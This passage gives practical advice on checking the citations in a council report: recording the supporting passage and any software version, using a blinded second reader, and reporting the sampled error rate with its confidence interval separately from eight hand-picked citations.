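The passage is the most important field, because it lets another reader disagree with the verdict without repeating the search. *Der Spiegel*'s checkers also have a mark for statements they can't verify, and another for corrections the author refused. Both marks are worth copying, since a blank entry could mean that a citation was sound or that nobody looked at it. If software took part, the record should include its version. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a system that stores this for each sentence, together with separate human judgements and whether they agreed.

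A second reader should judge some of the same citations without seeing the first reader's verdicts. In *Beyond fabrication*, the second reader also couldn't see the automated checker's verdicts. For the council report, a second reading of ten citations would take less than an hour and show whether the two readers mean the same thing by "serious".

The summary for the council should give the numbers and the method, for example that two of 36 randomly chosen citations were seriously wrong. The 95% confidence interval for that error rate is about 2% to 18%, or between 3 and 35 of the 192 citations outside the marked eight. The summary should report the eight separately, because the evaluator chose them for their importance and they cannot be used to estimate the average error rate.
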